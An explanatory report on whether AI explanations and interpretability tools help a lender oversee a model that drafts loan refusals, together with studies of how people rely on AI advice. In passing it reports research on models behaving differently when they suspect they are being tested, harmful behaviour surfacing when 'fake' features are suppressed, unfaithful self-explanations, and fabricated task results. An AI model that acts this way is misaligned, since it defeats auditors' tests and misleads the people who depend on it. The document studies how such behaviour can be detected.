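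Each reason in a draft contains two claims. In "We recommend refusal because of a missed card payment in March", the first is that the credit record shows a missed payment, and the second is that this payment led to the recommendation. A loan officer can check the first claim by opening the file, and ordinary software can often check it automatically. Testing the second requires reruns of the model with the missed payment removed, because reading alone can't settle it.

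The model's account is still useful because it helps staff choose which of several hundred lines in the bank statements to test, instead of guessing. If a draft or a chain of thought mentions the applicant's nationality as a risk, the lender should stop and investigate. But the model may still be using nationality even if neither mentions it or its attribution score is low.

The lender should also stop its software from copying draft reasons straight into refusal letters. In the disputed file, "insufficient income" might have passed a fact check because the applicant's income was low, even though that wasn't the reason for the refusal.

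## What can be learned by examining the inside of the model?

The lender's developers can rerun a file to show that a missed payment leads to refusal, but this doesn't show what the model does with that information. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, try to find out. They look mainly at activations, the numbers that each layer calculates while the model processes a text. Activations differ for every file and every token in it, while the model's parameters stay the same for every applicant.

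Reading a model's activations requires access that a customer renting the model doesn't have. We therefore assume for now that the lender runs an open-weight model on its own server.

### Breaking activations into features

A layer contains thousands of simple units called neurons, each of which produces one number. Most neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts rather than to a single concept such as debt or income, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

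A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull the overlapping patterns apart. The patterns it finds are called features.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and store the activations from one layer.
2. The autoencoder converts each set of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero.
3. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed pattern per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The result is x̂.
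4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make ‖x − x̂‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> |f<sub>i</sub>| as small as possible.
5. A person or another AI system reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and gives it a label, such as "late payment".

The first part of the formula measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second part is a penalty that keeps most feature strengths at zero, and λ sets its weight. The penalty also has unwanted effects. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, proposes a different design to reduce them.

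A model with two neurons can show how the penalty works. Suppose a missed payment has the pattern (1, 0), low income has (0, 1) and freelance work has (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' activations are 0.6 and 0.8, the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly as freelance work at strength 1, or as a missed payment at 0.6 plus low income at 0.8. The penalty favours freelance work because its strength is 1, while the other two strengths add up to 1.4. If the applicant actually has a salaried job, a missed payment and a low income, the autoencoder will have identified the wrong concept even though it rebuilt the activations perfectly.

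Nobody has a list of the concepts a real model uses, so it is hard to know how many of them sparse autoencoders miss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The share may be higher or lower in real models, which contain far more concepts than anyone has listed. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

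### Simpler detectors often work as well

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one thing. Linear probes also take very little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

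*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, found that sparse autoencoders sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods also matched them at finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. The researchers left open whether the autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

A validator who knows what to look for should therefore start with a probe. For example, a lender could label a few thousand bank statements and train a probe on them to find out whether the model registers signs of illness. Sparse autoencoders still have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, because they need no labelled examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has more than 25 authors, including many of the people who build these tools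 and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Tracing the path to one word

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the output. For that, researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and finally the next token. (Another method with the same name, described earlier, traces influence between sentences of the model's draft.)

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to build a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the original neurons. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of the others, removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. The replacement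 doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the graph also includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for the difference.

For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. The original model named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with California ones. Some agreement between graph and experiment is automatic because the technique holds part of the model fixed during the test, so the researchers gave most weight to changes in the model's final output.

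The researchers' medical example is the closest to a regulated decision. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and asked which other symptom a clinician should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances". Its active features included several for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about reduced appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem. This is good evidence that the model used an unstated diagnosis. The equivalent in lending would be finding that a model had classed an applicant as a gambler without saying so.

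Lindsey and colleagues warn that this was one brief case with textbook symptoms. In another example, a man had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. The graph didn't make clear whether the model had weighed the two likely diagnoses against each other.

### The sum the model did another way

The same study compared a model's computation with the model's own explanation of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, and the graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The model combined these results to get 95.

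When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contained none of these steps. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to do sums and to describe them through separate processes, and that its descriptions imitate the explanations in its training data.

An executive may find the arithmetic case more persuasive than the planted-hint experiments, because nobody tried to mislead the model and its answer was right. The case shows that a model can give a correct answer with a textbook explanation after using a different method, though it doesn't show how often this happens. Similarly, a draft that recommends refusing credit could give the reasons a credit analyst would normally give, even if the model reached the recommendation another way.

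### How far the graphs are from routine use

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

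A loan file can run to 20,000 tokens. Even if an analyst needed only three hours to trace each one, tracing 10,000 refusals a year would take 30,000 hours, the work of about 17 full-time specialists. If the success rate stayed at a quarter, 7,500 refusals would still lack a satisfying explanation. Each graph also explains the choice of just one token, which might be enough for the word "refuse" but not for a page of reasons.

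The researchers are equally cautious about using the graphs as a safety check. They think there is a significant chance that the method would miss a dangerous computation, so finding none is only modest evidence that a model is safe. A lender could use a graph to investigate one serious complaint, but failing to find bias wouldn't show that the system is unbiased.

### Turning internal states into sentences

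Some researchers try to avoid the labelling work by training language models to describe activations in ordinary words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. These models matched or beat the best existing methods on tests that imitate a model audit.

An activation oracle always gives an answer but doesn't indicate how likely that answer is to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate the oracle's confidence. In the test, the oracle had to recover a secret word from models trained not to reveal it. When the auditor could list the possible words in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. A lender could do the same with a list of possible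 reasons for refusing a loan, but the list has to include the true reason, and Earnest's drop-down menu sometimes didn't.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train such a tool without known answers. One model turns a set of activations into a short text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers measure as

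fraction of variance explained = 1 − (rebuilding error / variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means the method does no better than guessing the average activations every time, and 1 is perfect. On Anthropic's models, the method scored 0.6 to 0.8. This shows that the text carries a lot of information about the activations, but not that any particular sentence in it is true. In principle, the two models could develop a code that only they understand. The researchers limit that risk by first training both models on ordinary summaries and penalising them for drifting too far.

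The researchers therefore looked for other evidence. They converted a model's activations into text while it was composing a rhyme, and the text was about a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited text back into activations, and put the difference into the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

In a more practical case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this lead and confirmed it when they found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

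The texts also contain false statements about what the model has read. For example, if a document mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of these errors doesn't fall with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. A validator could use these patterns to decide where to look, but shouldn't put a description of an applicant's file into a report without checking it.

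Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the tool's errors on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding true statements in a short final stage of training. When they gave this reward throughout training, the tool mostly learned to be vague. To test whether the tool could detect fabrication, they gave the model clerical tasks, such as looking up a record, that it could not complete because information was missing, and kept the cases in which it invented the result without saying so. The test raised a false alarm on about 1% of honest transcripts. For the lender, that would mean 400 needless checks a year, which would be acceptable if the tool caught many inventions. But the catch rate varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare versions of the tool.

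Most of these results come from Anthropic's staff or research fellows, and other AI models did much of the scoring. Independent researchers would need to replicate the results before a lender relied on them.

### Reading the words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a more mathematical approach. Their "Jacobian lens" estimates which words the current activations make the model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

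J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub> ]

Here h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activations at layer ℓ, and h<sub>final</sub> is those at the last layer, from which the model calculates the next token. The fraction measures how much a small change in h<sub>ℓ</sub> changes h<sub>final</sub>, and E means the average over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a file's activations by J<sub>ℓ</sub> gives an estimate of their effect on the last layer, which software converts into a ranked list of words.

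In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3<sup>2</sup> − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer", and when the researchers swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

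The researchers then split the model's full pattern for each concept into the part the lens can express and the rest. The expressible part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. So the lens finds the small part of the activations that determines what a model can report about itself.

Most of the model's processing lies outside that part. When researchers suppressed that part, the model could still write fluently and recall simple facts, according to Anthropic's summary. The basic lens also reads only single tokens, so it could miss a concept that takes several, such as "missed card payment".

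### Knowing something about an applicant and using it

Tools for examining the inside of a model are better at showing what information it holds than whether that information affects a decision, and a lender needs to know both.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal information missing from its answers. They gave Qwen3-8B English essays by native speakers of nine languages, blog posts by writers of different ages, and extracts from old books, then asked about each author or period in 32 wordings. The model's answers were nearly always more accurate when it was given the descriptions of its own activations instead of the documents. The activations evidently contained information about the writers that didn't readily appear in the model's answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could infer much of this information from the text alone.

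Applicants' letters to the lender may reveal their first language. American lenders cannot legally discriminate by national origin, so a chief risk officer might want to ask the model whether it can tell where applicants come from. The experiment suggests that a "no" would be weak evidence that it can't.

But a model can recognise an applicant's first language without letting it change the recommendation. To test whether descriptions can show if a piece of information affected a model's answer, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer 30 times, then a wrong answer on the final question. When the model got the final question wrong, the researchers removed the square to check whether it had caused the error. They then tried to identify the errors caused by the square from the descriptions alone. Neither their improved design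 nor longer training made the descriptions more useful for this.

Bazzani and Mossing also cite *Would this change your answer?*, the 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues that automated the rerunning of edited prompts. In that study, several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better at predicting whether an edit would change a model's behaviour than a method that read only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do with a different input. This is plausible, since activations record only what the model calculated for the file it was given.

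The lens can also miss information that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue a passage written in the past tense. It continued in the right tense, so it must have used that information, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked the model directly when the events happened. Likewise, a readout without "foreign" or "woman" doesn't show that the model ignores nationality or sex. The lender can test this more directly by changing those details in the file and counting how often the recommendation changes.

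### Does the law need a view inside the model?

Amodei argues that companies avoid AI in some valuable uses because they can't set firm limits on what an opaque model might do, and a few mistakes there could be very harmful. He adds that in some cases the inability to see inside a model is "literally a legal blocker", as in mortgage assessments, which the law requires lenders to explain.

This overstates what American law requires. Under Regulation B, the lender needs the true principal reasons, not an account of how the model combined them, and it can support those reasons with reruns, without examining the inside of the model. Amodei is right that opacity makes compliance harder, because a lender that can't find the true reasons can't lawfully send the letter. Some enforcers may also want more than reruns, as Massachusetts did when it required Earnest to use "interpretable models".

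One could reply to Amodei that testing behaviour is enough, because applicants experience the model's recommendation, not its activations. A validator can measure how often the system is wrong and for whom, and those figures remain valid whatever happens inside the model. This reply is convincing for most of what a lender has to establish, particularly since internal tools haven't yet predicted the effect of edits better than reading the transcript has.

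Evidence from a model's behaviour is weaker if the model behaves differently when tested. Amodei's main concern is deception, and he compares relying on behaviour to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. A related problem is that a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The signs were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Gurnee and colleagues report that suppressing internal patterns such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that a model had not shown before.

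These experiments concerned safety tests, and nobody has shown that a model treats invented loan applicants differently from real ones. But a validator who tests only on invented files assumes that the model treats both the same. The model's behaviour alone may not show whether that assumption is true, and internal tools can help to check it.

Amodei doesn't think governments should mandate internal examinations of models yet, because it isn't clear what such a law would require. In 2025 he expected a reliable "MRI for AI" to take five to ten years, though Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A chief risk officer who signs off without such an examination is therefore not skipping a standard check.

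### Why a firm that rents a model cannot run these tools

All these methods need the model's activations, and testing a finding means changing them partway through a calculation and letting the model continue. A lender that rents a model as a service sends text and gets text back. To calculate the activations itself, it would need the model's parameters, which suppliers of closed models don't release.

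The public tools work on open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released natural language autoencoders for several. A lender with its own server could use these tools if it hired people who know how to run them. But it couldn't apply what it learned from an open model to the closed model it rents, since the two may handle the same file differently.

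Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) complained to the US government in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that American AI companies block the access interpretability researchers need. They cited the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system that gives researchers secure access to a model's computations. A supplier could offer accredited examiners similar access without giving them a copy of the model.

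Amodei wants the law to require developers to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic already publishes some of this in its models' system cards. Bazzani and Mossing describe a finding from the Claude Opus 4.8 card that the model sometimes appeared to reason about a grader nobody had mentioned. The finding shows that the supplier examines its models, but the lender learns almost nothing from it about how the model treats freelance income.

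A more useful disclosure would name the exact model version, the tools, and the number and type of prompts examined. It would also give the share of prompts on which the tools found nothing usable, and state whether altering a feature changed the output as predicted. Without the last two details, a few impressive diagrams could come from the quarter of cases in which the method worked. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially in industries that value explanations, so lenders can expect to see such diagrams in sales presentations.

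The lender could also ask the supplier to run a test designed for lending. The lender might send 200 pairs of invented files that are identical except for signs of the applicant's nationality. The supplier would look for features that respond to nationality, suppress them and report how many recommendations changed, without having to reveal its parameters. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get such a test, though a group of lenders might. The lender would have to trust the supplier about the features, but it could run the same 200 pairs through the rented service and count how often nationality changed the recommendation.

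## Do explanations help managers catch wrong outputs?

Even a true explanation protects loan applicants only if the loan officer uses it to reject bad recommendations. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people use advice from AI. Many of these experiments recruited the public through paid task websites, and far fewer tested managers.

### Executives and a share price

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Harvard Business Review, 2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and asked them to privately forecast the price a month later. They then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterward, everyone made a second forecast.

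Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that the ChatGPT users and the discussion groups started from similar forecasts, but the ChatGPT users then raised theirs by $5.11 on average, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the second forecasts proved less accurate than the first for the ChatGPT users and more accurate for the discussion groups. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion groups became less likely to do so.

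The accuracy result is weaker than it looks because everyone forecast the same stock. Raising a forecast hurt accuracy and lowering it helped, mainly because Nvidia's price ended below most of the first forecasts. If the price had soared, the same behaviour would have made the ChatGPT users' forecasts more accurate. The version of ChatGPT they used also had no live market data. The finding about overconfidence doesn't depend on the share price, but decimals are a crude measure of it, since a participant may have copied a figure from the screen.

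The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have extended the past trend, that its detailed and confident answers may have impressed the executives, and that colleagues may have restrained each other because nobody wanted to look naive. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also had no group that used both ChatGPT and discussion, the combination the researchers recommend. The result is useful to the lender because it shows experienced people changing their minds after reading a confident text, even though no text could settle the question.

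*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked on business problems. One problem had a right answer that the researchers expected GPT-4 to miss, because details in the interview notes changed the conclusion suggested by the spreadsheet. About 84% of the consultants working without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to the tool. Because the researchers chose a problem they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, the results can't show how often such failures happen. But they do show that capable people with all the evidence in front of them can do worse when given a fluent wrong answer than when working without AI.

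Professionals sometimes give AI too little weight. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's accounting estimates. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

How a firm presents its AI tools may matter too. In a BCG study of more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals, nearly a third of managers framed AI as a teammate or employee, and more than 20% listed AI agents on organisation charts (Fortune, 2026). According to the magazine, the practice makes human employees worse at their jobs.

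### Automation bias and the feeling of understanding

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a loan officer confirms an AI's refusal for low income although the bank statements show a good salary. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. An explanation may encourage errors of omission, because it directs the officer's attention to the facts it cites rather than those it leaves out.

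Explanations can also make people think they understand more than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write down, step by step, how a device works and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People mistake familiarity with a thing, or a rough idea of its parts, for knowledge of how it works, and notice only when they try to explain it. A chief risk officer who has sat through a supplier's presentation can test their own understanding in the same way, by trying to explain to a colleague, without the slides, why the system would refuse a freelance applicant with no debts.

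In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged from eleven facts whether each loan applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. Some got explanations on a dashboard, and others could ask for them in a chat. Chat users understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied too much on its advice. Overreliance was worse when the chat ran on a large language model. The researchers suspect that both kinds of explanation produced an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system better than they do.

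Even with full access to a model's rules, humans can understand only up to about seven rules or nodes, according to a 2023 article by Candelon and colleagues that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. Candelon and colleagues base this on cognitive load theory, which deals with the limits of working memory. The number recalls George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven", which was partly about how many unrelated items people can repeat back after hearing them once. A manager with a printed list of rules doesn't have to hold them all in memory, so the figure is better read as a warning than as a measured limit.

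Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested the idea more directly in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 participants to work out what simple models would predict, both before and after a small change to the input. Participants became less accurate as the number of operations in the calculation grew. This supports the claim that people struggle to follow complex models, but it doesn't show that the limit is seven.

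### Showing people the whole formula

If seeing how a model works helps people catch its errors, the effect should be clearest with a model simple enough to print on the screen. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula with all its weights, and others saw only its prediction. The formula used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others, but its predictions were practically the same for everyone.

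People who saw the two-fact formula became better at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact formula.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula, including that weight, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Too much information seems to have caused this. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups.

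This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that openness leads to scrutiny, because the explanation was complete and true, and a language model can't offer one like that. Still, the participants were amateurs who had practised on ten apartments. An estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms at once, just as a loan officer with 20 years' experience might notice the wrong tax code on a payslip.

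### Reasons make people accept right and wrong advice

In many early experiments, explanations seemed to improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was usually far more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would raise their scores. In one study, people classified others' incomes correctly 65% of the time on their own and 73% with AI, but the AI alone would have scored 75%.

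Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, and tested 1,626 users. Two tasks were to judge whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, and the third was to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some users saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw reasons, given as highlighted words or sentences in the reviews and as short written arguments for the logic questions.

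On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the recommendation and the percentage were right 89% of the time. Adding reasons brought no further gain (88%). Reasons made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so people were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The logic questions showed the same pattern. Reasons written by a human expert didn't significantly improve accuracy either, though users tended to rate that kind of help more highly. The lender therefore can't tell whether draft reasons work by asking loan officers if they like them.

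The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasons for the chosen answer did about 5% better than those who saw only the percentage. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues think that seeing a few of them may have taught people to be careful.

Later work on loan decisions suggests that the type of explanation matters. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared four types, including Shapley scores and counterfactuals, with AI advice alone and with no AI. Counterfactuals improved participants' decisions but Shapley scores didn't, even though people found counterfactuals harder to understand. Each participant judged only eight applications after eight for practice, so the result is weak evidence about loan officers who handle dozens a day.

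### Longer answers sound more certain

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied the kind of text that the lender's officers read. They showed 301 people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They scored the judgements by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

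People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the wording of the explanations didn't convey it.

The researchers then varied the length and wording of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference too small to treat as real. A typical long explanation from one of the models was 115 words, shorter than the lender's drafts, which fill a page.

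When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, hesitant for low and confident for high, people were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own final answers didn't improve, because a person who suspects that an answer is wrong still needs the knowledge to find the right one. When people overruled the model in the multiple-choice tests, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right on 39% of the same questions.

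These results come from 2023 and 2024 models and from participants who mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but their mistakes may be harder to notice. A loan officer knows more about lending than these participants knew about physics and should do better than 0.6, but the lender would have to measure that to be sure.

### What hundreds of experiments add up to

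Single experiments can mislead, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 of them from January 2020 to June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which puts different measures on a common scale:

g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of half that, or five points. The full formula for g also includes a minor correction for small samples.

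People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Whether people or the AI were more accurate alone mattered more. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

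Two tasks from a study in the pool show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People alone identified birds correctly in 81% of images, and with the AI they reached 90%. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time, and with the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust advice about it.

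In October 2026 the same team published a follow-up on generative AI only (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the earlier study, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone.

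The new analysis differs from the old one on explanations. It found larger gains over people working alone in studies where the AI explained itself. The researchers call this finding exploratory because those studies may have differed in other ways too. They also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. An experiment like Bansal's, which assigns explanations at random, is stronger evidence on whether they improve decisions.

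Both findings could be true of the lender. Suppose 2,000 of its 40,000 drafts a year recommend the wrong decision. Without reasons, officers overrule 40% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the right ones. With reasons, they agree more often, overruling only 30% of the wrong drafts and 2% of the right ones.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts that officers correct | 800 | 600 |
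| Right drafts that officers spoil | 1,900 | 760 |
| Wrong final decisions | 3,100 | 2,160 |

The reasons improve the lender's overall accuracy, but officers catch a quarter fewer of the model's errors. If the chief risk officer saw only the overall accuracy, this would look like a success. In this example, the lender would also do better without the officers, since the model alone makes 2,000 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern for tasks at which AI is stronger than people. This doesn't settle who should decide, because people may also be involved for legal or ethical reasons.

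### When explanations do help

Explanations are most useful for catching wrong outputs when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's suggestions. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference because people could check the answer just as quickly without them. In hard mazes, people followed bad advice less often when an explanation made the suggested route easy to check. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, so accepting advice without checking it is partly a choice.

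By this standard, the lender's drafts are mixed. An officer can check "The credit record shows a missed card payment in March" in seconds if the draft gives the page, but checking "The applicant's finances are unstable" could take half an hour, and officers might still disagree. Nobody can check at the time of the decision whether an applicant will repay, just as the executives could not check next month's share price. Explanations can therefore help officers catch factual errors much more easily than errors of judgement.

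Another approach makes people think before they see the advice. For *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. In some versions, people had to decide first, wait for the recommendation or ask for it. They relied on wrong advice less in these versions than when they saw the recommendation and its explanation straight away, but they still sometimes followed it. The versions that reduced this reliance most were also the ones people liked least. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a firm could see good results from those staff and poor ones from the rest.

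Deciding before seeing the advice isn't enough by itself. The executives wrote down a forecast before they consulted ChatGPT, and it still moved them in the wrong direction. Participants in the conversational loan study also decided first, but still relied too much on the advice. But in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's third experiment, people who could see the model's formula corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two experiments. They had estimated all 12 apartment prices before they heard that a model existed. Perhaps they examined each apartment more carefully because they didn't expect help.

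Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same whether people saw the simple formula or only the output of the more complex one. If a loan officer records a view before opening the draft, the bank can similarly measure how often the draft changes that view and check whether the changes are improvements. Without that first record, the bank can't distinguish an officer who agrees with the draft from one who hasn't thought about it.

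### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

None of these methods works if nobody reads the file. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described an extreme case in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures the company would pay for, and sent mismatches to one of its doctors for denial. According to Cigna's internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

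Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment. A denial can still leave the patient with the bill. The company has also said that PxDx is simple sorting technology that doesn't use AI.

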